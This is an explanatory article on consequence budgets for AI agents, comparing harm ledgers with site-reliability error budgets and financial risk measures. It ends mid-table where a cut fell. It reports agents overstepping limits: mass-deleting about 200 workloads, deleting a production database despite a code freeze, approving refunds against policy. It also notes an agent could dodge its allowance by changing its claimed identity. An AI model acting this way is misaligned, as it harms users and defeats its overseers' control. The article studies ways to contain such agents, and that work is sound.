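# Consequence budgets for AI agents: choosing the units, sizes and currencies

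## What a consequence budget is and what has to be decided

A consequence budget is a limit on the total harm, actual or risked, that an AI agent may cause in a set period before it must stop or ask a person. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on other computer systems, such as sending an email, issuing a refund or deleting a file. Researchers proposed several such budgets in 2026, under names such as "irreversibility budget" and "risk budget". These budgets count harm in different ways.

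*Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, a conference talk by Sachin Malhotra (2026), describes an incident at the AI company Anthropic, on the team that maintains the systems for testing and merging engineers' code. An agent was cleaning up workloads, the jobs that engineers leave running on shared computers. It chose which ones to delete by passing a list through several stages. One stage came out empty, which removed the filter, so the selection matched every workload. The agent deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds, affecting roughly 20 engineers. Some were long training runs that may not have saved their progress, so the true loss remains unmeasured.

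The agent broke no rule. It ran on Malhotra's own access token, the credential that determines what its holder may do in a system, and he had permission to delete all 200. Taking away the delete permission would prevent a repeat, but it would also stop a cleanup agent from doing its job. A human would have to go back to pressing Enter on the agent's behalf whenever a legitimate deletion came up.

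### Why a list of permissions is hard to write

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop until it has finished a task. A tool is a function that other software provides, such as "search the mailbox" or "refund an order". A tool call is a request to run that function with particular values, such as a refund of $38 on order 4471. An agent asked to find every mention of an event in recent emails and save a summary will call a search tool, a retrieval tool and a file-writing tool, choosing each step based on the result of the last. The model only writes the requests. Ordinary software executes them, and can also count, price or refuse them.

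The principle of least privilege is an old computer security rule for deciding which requests to allow. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They said the rule's main purpose is to limit the damage from accident or error. The cleanup incident fits that description well, since no attacker was involved.

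The rule assumes that someone knows what the job needs. The developer of a phone app knows this because the app has a fixed set of purposes. The developer lists the app's permissions before anyone installs it, and a reviewer can check the list against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such fixed program, only a request in ordinary language that may change a minute later. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The minimal permission is to open that page and write in that comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the minimal permission is different.

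*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives figures for a similar case. A coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a common type of broad credential can use about 40 tools in every repository its user can reach, and 16 of those tools can change things. It needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one repository. A credential limited to those two would be safe, but it would fail on the user's next request, to repair a broken build.

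The usual approach is to give the agent narrow permissions and have it ask for more. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The prompts therefore stopped very few actions, though this doesn't by itself show that users approved them without reading, since most requests may have been reasonable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) relays an account of a year of internal deployments at one organisation, in which narrow permissions left agents reasoning from partial information and broad ones let small mistakes do large damage.

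Some writers doubt that the list is so hard to write. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that organisations settled for broad, role-based permissions only because nobody could re-issue a human employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can work out the permissions when the task is assigned. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock proposes that a person write a template once for each type of task, and that every run get a short-lived credential limited to what the template allows. He concedes that someone still has to decide what "least" privilege means, and that policy owners may grant too much to avoid support tickets.

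Both proposals would have helped at Anthropic. A credential that covered only one engineer's workloads would have protected everyone else's, but the agent could still have deleted all of that engineer's workloads, because deleting workloads was its task. A permission specifies which actions an agent may take and on what, but not how many it may take, how fast, or with what total effect. A budget can set those limits.

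### From counting actions to counting harm

Malhotra's main proposal is to cap all writes (actions that change something) with an allowance that refills over time. The agent needs no approval until it reaches the limit, after which the system rejects requests until capacity returns. After the incident, a neighbouring team capped deletions per hour for each type of resource and each namespace (a walled-off area of the cluster). Humans can override the cap, but the override does not run inside an agent's session. Malhotra estimates that such a limit would have stopped the cleanup after a few tens of workloads.

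He adds two tests for deciding how much room to give an agent. The first is whether a mistake is easy to notice. If an agent wrongly switches a disabled software test back on, the build visibly fails and someone switches the test off again. If it wrongly disables a software test, every check stays green while a bug reaches customers. Malhotra's team therefore lets its agent re-enable software tests but leaves disabling them to a person. The second is the undo test, which asks whether the agent can restore the previous state by itself and how bad the result would be if it got the action wrong. Someone else has to approve any action that the agent cannot undo or that could cause unacceptable damage. AI Engineer's *Sachin Malhotra*, a profile from the conference's website, notes that the two tests can give different answers, since a mistake can be obvious and still impossible to reverse. The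 deletion of the 200 workloads was both.

A consequence budget gives each action a charge, the amount it takes from the budget, according to the harm it does or risks. A cap on deletions is not yet a consequence budget, because it counts deleting an idle test job the same as deleting a three-week training run. Mohammadi (2026) makes the same criticism of counting purchase orders in *The Irreversibility Budget*: a cancelled draft, a completed order and a signed long-term contract leave very different losses behind, so a system that counts each as one unit is either unsafe or too strict to be useful.

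The arithmetic is simple once the charges exist. Write B for the size of the budget and c for a charge. The next action may go ahead only if

c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n) + c(next) ≤ B,

where the first n charges are those already made in the current window, the period after which the budget refills. Suppose B is $500 a day, each refund costs its full amount, and today's refunds come to $460. A refund of $38 passes. A refund of $60 waits for a person.

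The sum includes the next action so that a single action can't take the agent past its limit. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), which proposes an irreversibility budget for military agents, has the agent pause once its running total has reached the limit. Under that rule, an agent whose total was $498 could still issue a $5,000 refund and pause afterwards. To prevent this, the proposal has the agent show its operator the planned actions and how much of the budget they are projected to use, which works only if the operator is watching.

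Software that the agent cannot alter has to keep the ledger, the running account of charges. Written instructions are not enough, because agents don't always follow them. Malhotra reports that one sentence of guidance in his agent's instruction file works about 80% of the time. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, after acknowledging the instruction to leave production alone. Nothing between the agent and the database enforced the freeze. The software also has to charge the right account. Malhotra observes that an agent that can state its own name can use up the allowance for "Sachin" and return as "Sachin two". In his team's system, a separate program sits between the agent and everything else and stamps each request with an identity that the agent cannot edit.

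### Budgets for computing are a different thing

Most budgets that companies now set for agents limit what the agents consume. Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens (unrelated to the access tokens above), and providers charge for them. *FinOps for AI Agents* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) therefore presents a system that traces token spending to individual agent runs and adjusts a run before it reaches a hard cap. Such limits also provide some safety. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) sets budgets for tool calls, changes per time window, tokens and spending to guard against runaway loops, which it describes as the most likely harm in practice because they can occur without an attacker.

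An agent's resource use is a poor guide to the consequences of its actions. One short tool call can delete a database, while an agent can spend a week reading public reports and use millions of tokens without harming anyone. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which deals with agents that run computer networks, sets budgets for tool calls, tokens and time, and a separate budget for risk, which it defines as a ceiling on the probability that a change breaks a rule. The risk budget is closer to a consequence budget, but it doesn't account for how bad the breach would be.

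### An online retailer's agent and the harms it can do

An online retailer might give its customer-service agent four tools, which let it issue refunds, email customers, read customer records and restart the order service, the program that accepts purchases. Agents like this are ordinary. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses one with tools for tracking orders and starting refunds as a teaching example. It advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether its effects are reversible and what they could cost.

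Giving the retailer's agent a consequence budget requires five decisions: which harms count, what unit to count them in, how large the budget is, how long its window lasts, and who has the authority to make the other four decisions. The choice of harms comes first because the other decisions depend on it. Each kind of harm has a native unit, the one people would naturally count it in.

| Harm | A plausible mishap | Native unit |
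|---|---|---|
| Lost money | The refund tool responds slowly, the agent tries again, and one customer receives the same refund three times | Dollars |
| Disclosed data | The agent answers a delivery question by pasting in the order history of another customer with the same name | Records disclosed |
| Outage | The agent restarts the order service at the busiest hour to clear one stuck order, and nobody can buy anything for twelve minutes | Minutes of outage |
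| Damaged reputation | The agent emails 40,000 customers an apology for a data breach that never took place | None that is obvious |

Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reports a real case like the one in the refund row: an IBM executive's account of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. In the disclosure row, the harm depends on what happens after the agent reads a customer's record. Reading it harms nobody if the contents stay inside the company. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) notes that a private read becomes a leak when a later action sends the data out. A ledger that assesses each tool call separately would show a permitted read followed by a permitted email, and would miss the leak.

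*Agent DoG* (2026), a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in agents, lists ten kinds of harm, including the four above. Two of the other six, damage to public services and to the wider information environment, hardly concern a retailer, but the remaining four do. The agent could tell a customer that a recalled heater is safe to use (physical harm), send a threatening payment demand to a grieving family (psychological harm), or grant refunds more readily to people who write fluent English (unfair allocation). It could also refuse refunds that customers are owed, which *Agent DoG* would class as a functional failure. A budget that counts only actions will miss these wrongful refusals, and a tight budget may make them more common.

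Surveys give a rough idea of which harms agents cause. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 technology executives, who reported an average of 54 agent incidents per organisation in the previous year that a person had to correct. They rated 17% of these as severe, or about nine per organisation. Of the severe incidents, 37% exposed data or breached security, 33% set off cascading system failures and 17% caused compliance problems. IBM's figures for the United Kingdom and Ireland also include loss of stakeholder trust, at 11%. The exact shares deserve little weight, because they rely on executives' recollections and were gathered by a company that sells AI systems and consulting. Still, the published categories don't include direct loss of money. A retailer that budgeted only for refunds, the easiest harm to count, could miss most severe incidents.

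### Unit, size, window and authority

Once the retailer has its list of harms, it needs to decide whether and how to add them up. It could convert them all to dollars or to points. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses points, giving each resource a score between 0 and 1 for the damage that an action on it could do, and subtracting the scores from a ceiling. Or the retailer could keep a separate limit in each native unit, such as dollars or number of records. Mohammadi allows for this by letting a charge be a list of numbers when money, data loss, availability and legal exposure can't be reduced to a single number. Software engineers who keep online services running have long used an "error budget" for failures, but it measures only one kind of harm, and the retailer has at least four.

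A budget's size and time window have to be chosen together. A refund budget of $100 a day and one of $700 a week allow about the same total over a year, but one bad morning can cost $700 under the weekly budget. The daily budget limits that loss to $100, but it also prevents the agent from issuing a legitimate $300 refund without a person's approval. Mohammadi notes that short windows limit sudden bursts while longer ones limit slow campaigns, which is a reason to use both at once. A budget that is too small also brings back the stream of approval requests it was meant to replace.

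The remaining question is who chooses. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes the developer of the model, the deployer who builds a working system around it, and the user who gives it tasks. The retailer is the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent and answers for it, so the choice would seem to be its own. For military agents, *The Controllability Trap* has developers build the accounting, procurement agencies check that nothing can bypass it, and commanders set the size of the budget for each mission. A retailer has no such chain of command for refunds and customer records. Its head of customer service hears about every slow refund and will want a generous budget, while its security officer will want a small one for anything that touches personal data. The customers whose records the agent can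 read would suffer most from a disclosure, but they have no part in the decision.

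## Error budgets in site-reliability engineering

Site-reliability engineering, which Google started more than two decades ago, is the work of keeping online services running. Engineers give each service an error budget, the amount of failure allowed in a given period, and hold back changes to any service that exceeds it. Some designers of agent budgets have borrowed the idea, and Google now checks error budgets before it lets AI agents act on its systems.

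### From a reliability target to a budget

A service level indicator (SLI) measures how well a service is working. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of its engineering workbook, recommends dividing the number of good events by the total number of events, such as successful requests by all requests. A service level objective (SLO) is the target for that ratio. The error budget is what the target leaves over:

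error budget = 1 − SLO

Suppose the retailer's order service has an SLO of 99.9%. Its error budget is 0.1%, so if a million requests arrive during the window, 1,000 of them may fail. Over thirty days, or 43,200 minutes, the same budget allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage. If the retailer's agent restarted the order service at a bad moment and took it down for twelve minutes, that mistake would use 28% of the month's budget.

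Google advises against a target of 100% availability. Customers reach a service through phones and internet connections that are often less reliable than the service, so beyond some point they can't notice improvements. Each further improvement also costs more than the last. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service with $1 million in revenue, where every request is worth the same. Raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would be worth $900, so the company shouldn't pay more than that. A perfect record would also mean never updating the service, because changes cause more outages than anything else.

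### Burn rate

An alert that fires only when the monthly budget runs out comes too late to prevent the damage. Engineers therefore watch the burn rate, which is how fast a service is using its budget relative to the pace that would use it up exactly at the end of the window. With a 99.9% target over 30 days, a steady error rate of 0.1% is a burn rate of 1, and the budget lasts the full 30 days. An error rate of 1% is a burn rate of 10, and the budget lasts three days, while a complete outage is a burn rate of 1,000.

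The share of the budget that a problem uses is

burn rate × (time elapsed ÷ length of the window).

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* suggests that losing 2% of a 30-day error budget in one hour is a reasonable threshold for paging an engineer. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so this threshold corresponds to a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4. The document also suggests a page for losing 5% in six hours, and a ticket for the next working day for losing 10% in three days. The longer periods catch losses that are too slow to trigger the one-hour alert.

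The same arithmetic works for any budget with a time window. If the retailer allowed its agent $15,000 of mistaken refunds a month, the hourly alarm would go off when mistaken refunds reached $300 within an hour.

Alarms help less when harm happens very fast. The cleanup agent at Anthropic finished in 90 seconds, so an engineer paged halfway through would have arrived too late. Google has the same problem with services that have a 99.999% availability target, because a complete outage uses up their monthly budget in 26 seconds. It therefore limits how much can break at once. If engineers release a change to only 1% of users, a total failure for those users takes 43 minutes to use up the budget, which is long enough for someone to step in. An agent could likewise delete two workloads, wait for a check, and then delete the rest.

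### What happens when the budget runs out

Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, sets out Google's model rules for a mobile game whose developers release new server software every day. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the service is back within its target. The only exemptions are security fixes and fixes for "P0" bugs, the highest-priority bugs, which everyone drops all other work to address.

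The cause of the failure affects what the developers do during the halt. They must work on reliability if their own bug or procedural mistake used up the budget. They may keep building features if the cause was a company-wide network problem, or another team's service that has already frozen its own releases. They still can't release those features during the halt, whatever the cause. This makes sense from the customers' side, since they have had a month of poor service regardless of who caused it.

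A single incident can also force a review before the budget runs out. If an incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must write a postmortem, an account of what went wrong, with at least one top-priority repair. For a 99.9% target, that threshold is about eight minutes of complete outage. If one class of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the team must add a top-priority item to address it to the next quarter's plan.

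The policy names its author, reviewer and approver, and sets a date about a year later for revisiting it. Google explains that reviewers check technical accuracy while approvers make the business decision. It says the product manager, the developers and the reliability engineers should all agree to the policy before anyone needs it. If they later disagree about the calculation or what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides. The retailer's head of customer service and its security officer could use a similar arrangement.

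Freezing releases also causes problems. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, call it a last resort. With a rolling 30-day window, a service that used up its whole budget in one day would stay frozen for a month, which they concede may be unacceptable. Developers who keep writing features during a freeze also build up a backlog, and Google expects more failures than usual in the week after a holiday freeze ends. For business emergencies, such as a product launch at a conference, Hilton and colleagues suggest a "silver bullet" that lets product managers override the freeze on rare occasions. Each use counts as a failure and requires a postmortem.

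### How many teams enforce the freeze

The main surveys don't show how many teams stop releases when the budget runs out. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) surveyed 572 professionals, of whom 46% used SLOs. Among the SLO users who answered the question, 90% took some action after missing a target, and 73% took internal action that wasn't disciplinary, which could include anything from a full release freeze to a meeting. Only 12% reviewed their targets after exceeding an error budget.

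More recent figures are no more direct. In Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026*, 24% of respondents said their teams used SLOs or similar budgets to detect or reduce slowdowns, while 67% said they used dashboards or alerts. The survey covered over 400 professionals, according to LogicMonitor (2026), the monitoring company that owns Catchpoint. Enforcing a freeze means resisting pressure to put release schedules ahead of reliability, and more than two thirds of respondents to the previous year's edition said they often felt that pressure, according to an announcement on Business Wire.

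GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* describes a milder policy. GitLab allows each group of developers about 20 minutes of failure in 28 days. A group that goes over must commit to reliability work and treat new features as secondary, but it can keep releasing them. A group that is over budget for three months in a row may face further restrictions. Groups can ask for a temporary exception, which a senior product manager and a senior infrastructure manager must approve. One group has a looser target of 99.79% so it can concentrate on long-term work.

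### What the shared number achieves

Google introduced error budgets to settle a recurring argument between developers and reliability engineers over releases. It judged developers by how quickly they released features, which gave them a reason to release often and test less, while reliability engineers, judged by how rarely the service failed, had a reason to resist every release. Each side also knew things the other didn't. In Google's telling, the compromise teams reached often depended on who negotiated better.

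An error budget replaces the argument between developers and reliability engineers over releases with a number both sides have accepted in advance. Monitoring software tracks how much of the budget remains. While some remains, developers may release, and the reliability engineers have no grounds to object. As it runs low, developers start asking for more testing because they don't want to lose their next launch. Google says this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

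Unspent budget is thus permission to take risks, and Google treats too much of it as a problem. McCoy and Forsgren describe Chubby, an internal Google service that failed so rarely that other teams built systems that couldn't run without it. When it did fail, those systems failed too, causing outages that customers could see. Google now takes Chubby down on purpose in any quarter when it hasn't failed enough by itself.

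This is Google's own account of its success, with no comparison group, but the mechanism is plausible. It depends on people being careful this month to get something they want next month. An AI agent may have no such stake in its allowance. At the retailer, a shared number could settle the dispute between customer service and security, but software would still have to enforce it on the agent.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

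*The CASE Framework* (2026), a control design for companies that run many agents, applies the formula almost unchanged:

B = (1 − SLO) × N,

where N is the number of decisions the agents make. Actions based on invented information, breaches of policy, steps outside the agent's remit and cost overruns all count against B, alongside ordinary failures. The agents get more freedom while the budget is healthy and more human review as it shrinks. If the retailer's agent made 20,000 decisions a month with a target of 99.9%, it could make 20 bad ones.

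But those 20 could be refunds that were each $5 too high, or 20 customers' order histories sent to strangers. Google raised this problem for ordinary software with the example of a contacts app, which can fail by not showing profile pictures or by showing one user's private contacts to another. Both failures may produce the same number of errors, but Google would take the whole service down to deal with the second. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) is more careful about this than *The CASE Framework*. It makes error-budget consumption one part of a wider risk budget that also covers security exposure and whether the agent's work is reversible, and it budgets money and human attention separately.

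Counting the bad events is hard too. In Google's worked example, a request counts as failed if the server returns a certain kind of error code. A refund to the wrong customer returns a success code. The mistake counts against the budget only if someone notices it, so an agent whose errors go unnoticed will appear reliable. *Energy as a Service-Level Objective (2026)*, which proposes extending error budgets to electricity use, comes closest to the original by classifying periods of time as good or bad. The retailer could likewise classify a day as bad if refunds exceeded $500, but a day at $501 and a day at $50,000 would then count equally.

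Error budgets also need many events. Google gives the example of a service that receives ten requests an hour and has a 99.9% target. It gets 7,200 requests in 30 days, so the target allows seven failures, and each uses 13.9% of the budget. Google's remedies include generating artificial requests and pooling several small services into one measurement. Rare agent actions are a much harder case. If the retailer's agent restarts the order service four times a month, it would need about 3,000 restarts without a failure, over more than 60 years, before anyone could be 95% confident that it meets a 99.9% target. Practice runs on a copy of the system would provide enough events sooner, provided the copy behaved like the real system.

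An error budget refills because last month's failed requests stop mattering. For example, a customer reloads the page and the order goes through. Some harms an AI agent can cause last beyond the budget's window. A customer's order history emailed to a stranger is still in the stranger's inbox when the window has passed, and a training run deleted with no saved progress is still gone.

Google engineers Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) reach a similar conclusion about their own products in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article for the computing association USENIX. They write that error budgets suited web services that stored little data of their own, but they want "error budgets of zero" for privacy breaches, data loss and breaches of regulation. Treynor Sloss coined the term "site-reliability engineering", so this criticism comes from inside the field.

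If every action that carries some risk of disclosure has a charge above zero, however, a budget of zero would prevent the retailer's agent from ever reading a record and then sending an email without asking. Falzone and Treynor Sloss look instead for hazard states, conditions in which a loss will follow if circumstances turn bad. Their example is a Google program that automatically reduced the computing allowance of services that seemed not to need it. In 2021 it received a wrong figure for an important service and scheduled a large cut. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody was notified of the pending cut, and it caused a major outage. The program worked as designed throughout, and the fixes the engineers found did not involve giving it a different error budget.

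The error-budget model fits small refunds and brief outages fairly well because they are frequent and mostly recoverable. It doesn't fit disclosures and permanent deletions well, which is one argument for giving them separate limits.

### How Google uses error budgets with its own agents

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a Google system that assesses the risk of every action an operations agent proposes. The agents don't have their own error budgets, but the state of the service's error budget is one input to the assessment, along with the time of day, current incidents and any releases in progress. For example, directing traffic away from a group of servers may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at peak regional demand. The paper doesn't give the weight of each input.

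The assessment helps to decide how much the agent may do alone. Google distinguishes five levels of autonomy:

| Level | The software's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Monitors at most | Investigates, decides and acts |
| L1, assisted | Investigates and suggests a cause or a fix | Approves the fix and carries it out |
| L2, partial autonomy | Prepares a fix and carries it out once approved | Approves each plan |
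| L3, high autonomy | Decides and acts alone in well-defined situations | Handles unfamiliar problems |
| L4, full autonomy | Manages the whole incident and changes course if a fix fails | No required part |

AI Operator, the agent that responds first to alerts, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. It can't change Google's systems directly. A separate control program receives the agent's plan, does a dry run, and checks that the action relates to an open incident. If the agent has asked to act alone and the risk score is high, the program lowers the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent's actions at once.

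AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often it chose the wrong fix. The time savings they measure come from tools that assist human engineers. Suggested causes shortened incidents by 10%, and automatically assembled dashboards shortened the incidents they covered by about 44%.

The error budget belongs to the service, so an agent's mistakes and a developer's bad release draw on the same allowance. The retailer could use such a budget to decide when the agent may restart the order service without asking. With 40 of its 43 minutes of downtime left, the service can probably absorb a twelve-minute mistake, so the agent could go ahead, but a person would decide if only five minutes were left. However, the budget may be low because the service is down at that moment, and a restart might fix it. Thurgood's policy allows urgent repairs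 during a release freeze for the same reason, and an agent's budget would need a similar exemption, or at least an engineer who answers quickly.

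## What each action is charged: counts, face value, expected loss or worst-case loss

The software behind a consequence budget has to set each charge before the agent acts, when nobody knows whether the action will go wrong. This differs from an error budget, which engineers charge after a request has failed and they can count the damage.

Suppose the retailer's agent wants to email 5,000 customers about a change in delivery times. There is a 1% chance that it will attach the wrong file, a list of other customers' orders, and that mistake would cost the retailer $500,000. The retailer could charge for the email in six ways:

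| Charge | Rule | What the retailer must know | Charge for the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | One unit per action | That an action is taking place | 1 |
| Face value | The nominal amount of the action | The amount in the request | $0 |
| Expected loss | Each possible loss times its probability, summed | Every loss and its probability | $5,000 |
| 95% value-at-risk | The smallest amount that covers the loss in at least 95% of cases | The loss at one point in the distribution | $0 |
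| 95% expected shortfall | The average loss in the worst 5% of cases | The worst losses and their probabilities | $100,000 |
| Maximum loss | The largest loss the action could cause | A ceiling on the loss | $500,000 |

### Counts and face value

A count needs the least information, but it can differ greatly from the amount it stands in for. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, measured this gap for spending on model calls. Many agent frameworks let developers limit the number of steps an agent takes, and some developers rely on that limit to control costs. Khan ran an agent that kept retrying a failed task, with step limits in place and a spending cap of $0.0054. On an Anthropic model, which gave longer replies, spending reached as much as 1,395% of the cap.

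Face value is nearly as easy, because the software can read it from the tool call. A $38 refund is charged at $38. For purchases, though, face value overstates the harm when the business can get some of its money back. In a simulation by Mohammadi, a business recovers 75% of a purchase on average, so a $15,000 order has an average residual loss of $3,750. Charging for residual loss let the simulated agents complete 1.8 times as much business as a cap on face value. Under face value, actions with no amount attached, such as emails, deletions and restarts, would also be charged nothing, even when they do harm.

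### Expected loss

The expected loss of an action is

p(1) × L(1) + p(2) × L(2) + …,

where each L is a possible loss, after any recovery, and each p is its probability. For the email this is 0.01 × $500,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $5,000.

The expected loss from a thousand actions is the sum of their individual expected losses, even if the actions tend to fail together. If the losses are also small, frequent and mostly independent, the actual total will usually be close to the expected one. Expected loss is therefore a sensible charge for small mistaken refunds.

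Charging each action its expected loss works badly for rare disasters. If each email a retailer's agent sends has a 1% chance of carrying the wrong file, and that mistake would lose the retailer $500,000, each email is charged $5,000. With a budget of $50,000 a month, the agent could send ten. The chance that at least one carries the wrong file is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and the loss would then be ten times the budget. The retailer would stay within budget on average over many years, but not in the month when the mistake happens. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) describes the same problem for a developer with $100 a month to spend on model calls. The developer loses service when actual spending passes $100, so choosing models by their average cost doesn't control the risk of running out.

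The 1% error rate also has to be estimated. If the agent has sent 100 similar emails without a mistake, its true error rate could still plausibly be 3%, which would triple the charge to $15,000.

### Value-at-risk

Mohammadi proposes charging each action its residual loss at a chosen quantile, such as the 95th percentile. Finance calls this value-at-risk:

95% value-at-risk = the smallest x for which P(loss ≤ x) ≥ 95%.

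Charging the 95th-percentile loss instead of the expected loss adds a margin for purchases where less money than usual is recovered. Recovery varies from one purchase to the next in Mohammadi's simulation, and the 95th-percentile loss is 52% of the price. A $15,000 order would therefore use $7,800 of the budget, about twice its expected loss.

The margin disappears when the chance of a loss is below the cutoff. The email causes no loss in 99% of cases, so its 95% value-at-risk is zero. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001), in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, call value-at-risk a "best of worst cases" measure, because it gives the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases and ignores how bad the others are. They note that a firm selling protection against an event with a probability below 5% can appear to have no risk. So can an agent whose mistakes are rare but cause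 very large losses.

A stricter quantile doesn't reliably help. The email's 99% value-at-risk is still zero, but its 99.5% value-at-risk is $500,000. The charge jumps from zero to the full loss at 99%, and the retailer's estimate of the error rate is far too imprecise to show which side of the jump the email is on.

Adding up the charges makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent sends six such emails, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. Each has a 95% value-at-risk of zero, so the ledger records a total of zero. But the chance of at least one mistake is

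1 − 0.99⁶ = 5.85%.

With five emails, the chance of a loss is 4.90%, so their combined 95% value-at-risk is zero. With six, the chance exceeds 5% and the combined value-at-risk rises to $500,000. The ledger would let through the sixth email, or even a six-hundredth, without recording any risk.

A risk measure is subadditive if the risk of several actions together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. A ledger that adds up charges depends on this property, and value-at-risk lacks it. The failure can occur even when the separate charges are above zero. In an example from Acerbi and colleagues, two bonds each have a value-at-risk of 8.9, but holding both has a value-at-risk of 27.8. Mohammadi acknowledges the problem but chose value-at-risk because operators know it and it takes little compute to simulate.

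### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall averages the losses beyond the cutoff. The worst 5% of outcomes for the email consist of the 1% in which the agent attaches the wrong file and another 4% in which nothing goes wrong:

(0.01 × $500,000 + 0.04 × $0) ÷ 0.05 = $100,000.

The exact definition of expected shortfall matters for all-or-nothing losses like this one. A common shortcut averages every loss at least as large as the value-at-risk. Here the value-at-risk is zero, so the shortcut averages all the cases and gives $5,000, which is the expected loss. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) gives a definition that avoids this error and proves that it is subadditive for losses with any distribution and any dependence between them.

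The ledger would record $600,000 for the six emails. If the mistakes are independent, the combined expected shortfall is about $515,000, so the ledger slightly overstates the risk. If the agent took all six attachments from the same folder, so that they were either all right or all wrong, the combined expected shortfall would be $600,000, which the sum of the separate charges still covers. Expected shortfall also changes gradually with the cutoff, and for one email it rises from $100,000 at 95% to $250,000 at 98% and $500,000 at 99%.

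Expected shortfall is still an average, however. A budget of $100,000 would allow the agent to send one email, but a wrong attachment would cost $500,000. Only a charge equal to the maximum loss rules this out, and the retailer would then need a budget of $500,000 before its agent could send the email. Expected shortfall also depends on estimates of rare events, about which the retailer has the least data. Acerbi and colleagues warn that a reported value-at-risk of €100 can have an error of €10,000 either way, and that expected shortfall requires the same care.

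### Charging the difference from a safe default

These charges all treat doing nothing as free. If the email warns customers that a heater may catch fire, leaving it unsent is dangerous too. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, a paper from an insurance researcher in Taiwan, therefore compares each action with a safe default, a more cautious action with the same purpose:

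charge = risk of the action − risk of the safe default.

The safe default for sending an email is to save it as a draft, and for paying an invoice it is to prepare the payment for someone to approve. If sending the heater warning had a risk of $100,000 and leaving it in drafts had a risk of $80,000, the charge would be the difference, $20,000. When the action is safer than the default, the charge is zero, so an agent can't earn extra budget by reducing risk. The operator must fix the defaults in advance so that no one can pick a risky default after seeing the charge to make the difference look small.

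Chen's formula works with many measures of risk, but the paper mainly uses one called entropic risk:

risk = (1/γ) × ln(average of e^(γ × loss)).

The number γ sets how much extra weight large losses get. If γ is 1/$100,000, the risk of the delivery-times email is about $90,600. With γ close to zero, the risk is close to the expected loss of $5,000, and with a very large γ it is almost the full $500,000. Chen chose this measure because it is consistent over time, meaning that if one plan will be at least as risky as another tomorrow, whatever happens in between, it is also at least as risky today. Expected shortfall can break this rule when the software recalculates it at every step, which matters for an agent that takes many steps.

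Calculating the exact charge for every action would take too long, so Chen's software uses an upper estimate. If the estimate fits within the remaining budget, the software allows the action and subtracts the whole estimate. Otherwise it blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a person. Chen proves that if there is at least a 95% probability that none of the estimates is too low, there is at least a 95% probability that the true charges for everything the agent did add up to no more than the starting budget. This is because the software checks each estimate against what is left, so the estimates can't add up to more than the budget, and if none of them is too low, the true charges can't either.

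The hard part is producing estimates that are high enough. One method Chen suggests, conformal prediction, sets a margin based on past errors. Its standard version assumes that new cases resemble old ones, and Chen notes that this assumption generally fails if the agent changes its behaviour in response to the charges.

The theorem also limits the risk the agent takes, but not the money it actually loses, so an agent can stay within a $100,000 budget and still lose $500,000. A companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), adds a guarantee about actual losses. The operator chooses an overall probability of failure, such as 5%, and divides it among the actions. Each charge must then be large enough that the probability of the actual loss exceeding it is no more than that action's share of the 5%.

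This fixes the problem with value-at-risk in the email example. If the agent may send six emails, each email's share is 0.83%. That is less than the 1% chance of a wrong file, so the software must charge the full $500,000 for each. If the agent may send only five, each share is 1% and the software can charge zero, because the chance of any mistake among the five is below 5%. The quantile becomes stricter as the number of actions grows, so for rare disasters the software soon has to charge the maximum loss.

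Chen doesn't claim that charging for risk makes an agent's behaviour safer overall. An agent with no safer way to do its job may refuse to do it.

### Which actions are free

Chen sorts actions into seven classes. The first three are free.

| Class | Example at the retailer | What happens if the charge doesn't fit the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Look up an order | No charge |
| Additive write | Save an internal note | No charge |
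| Small payment | Issue a $10 coupon | No charge |
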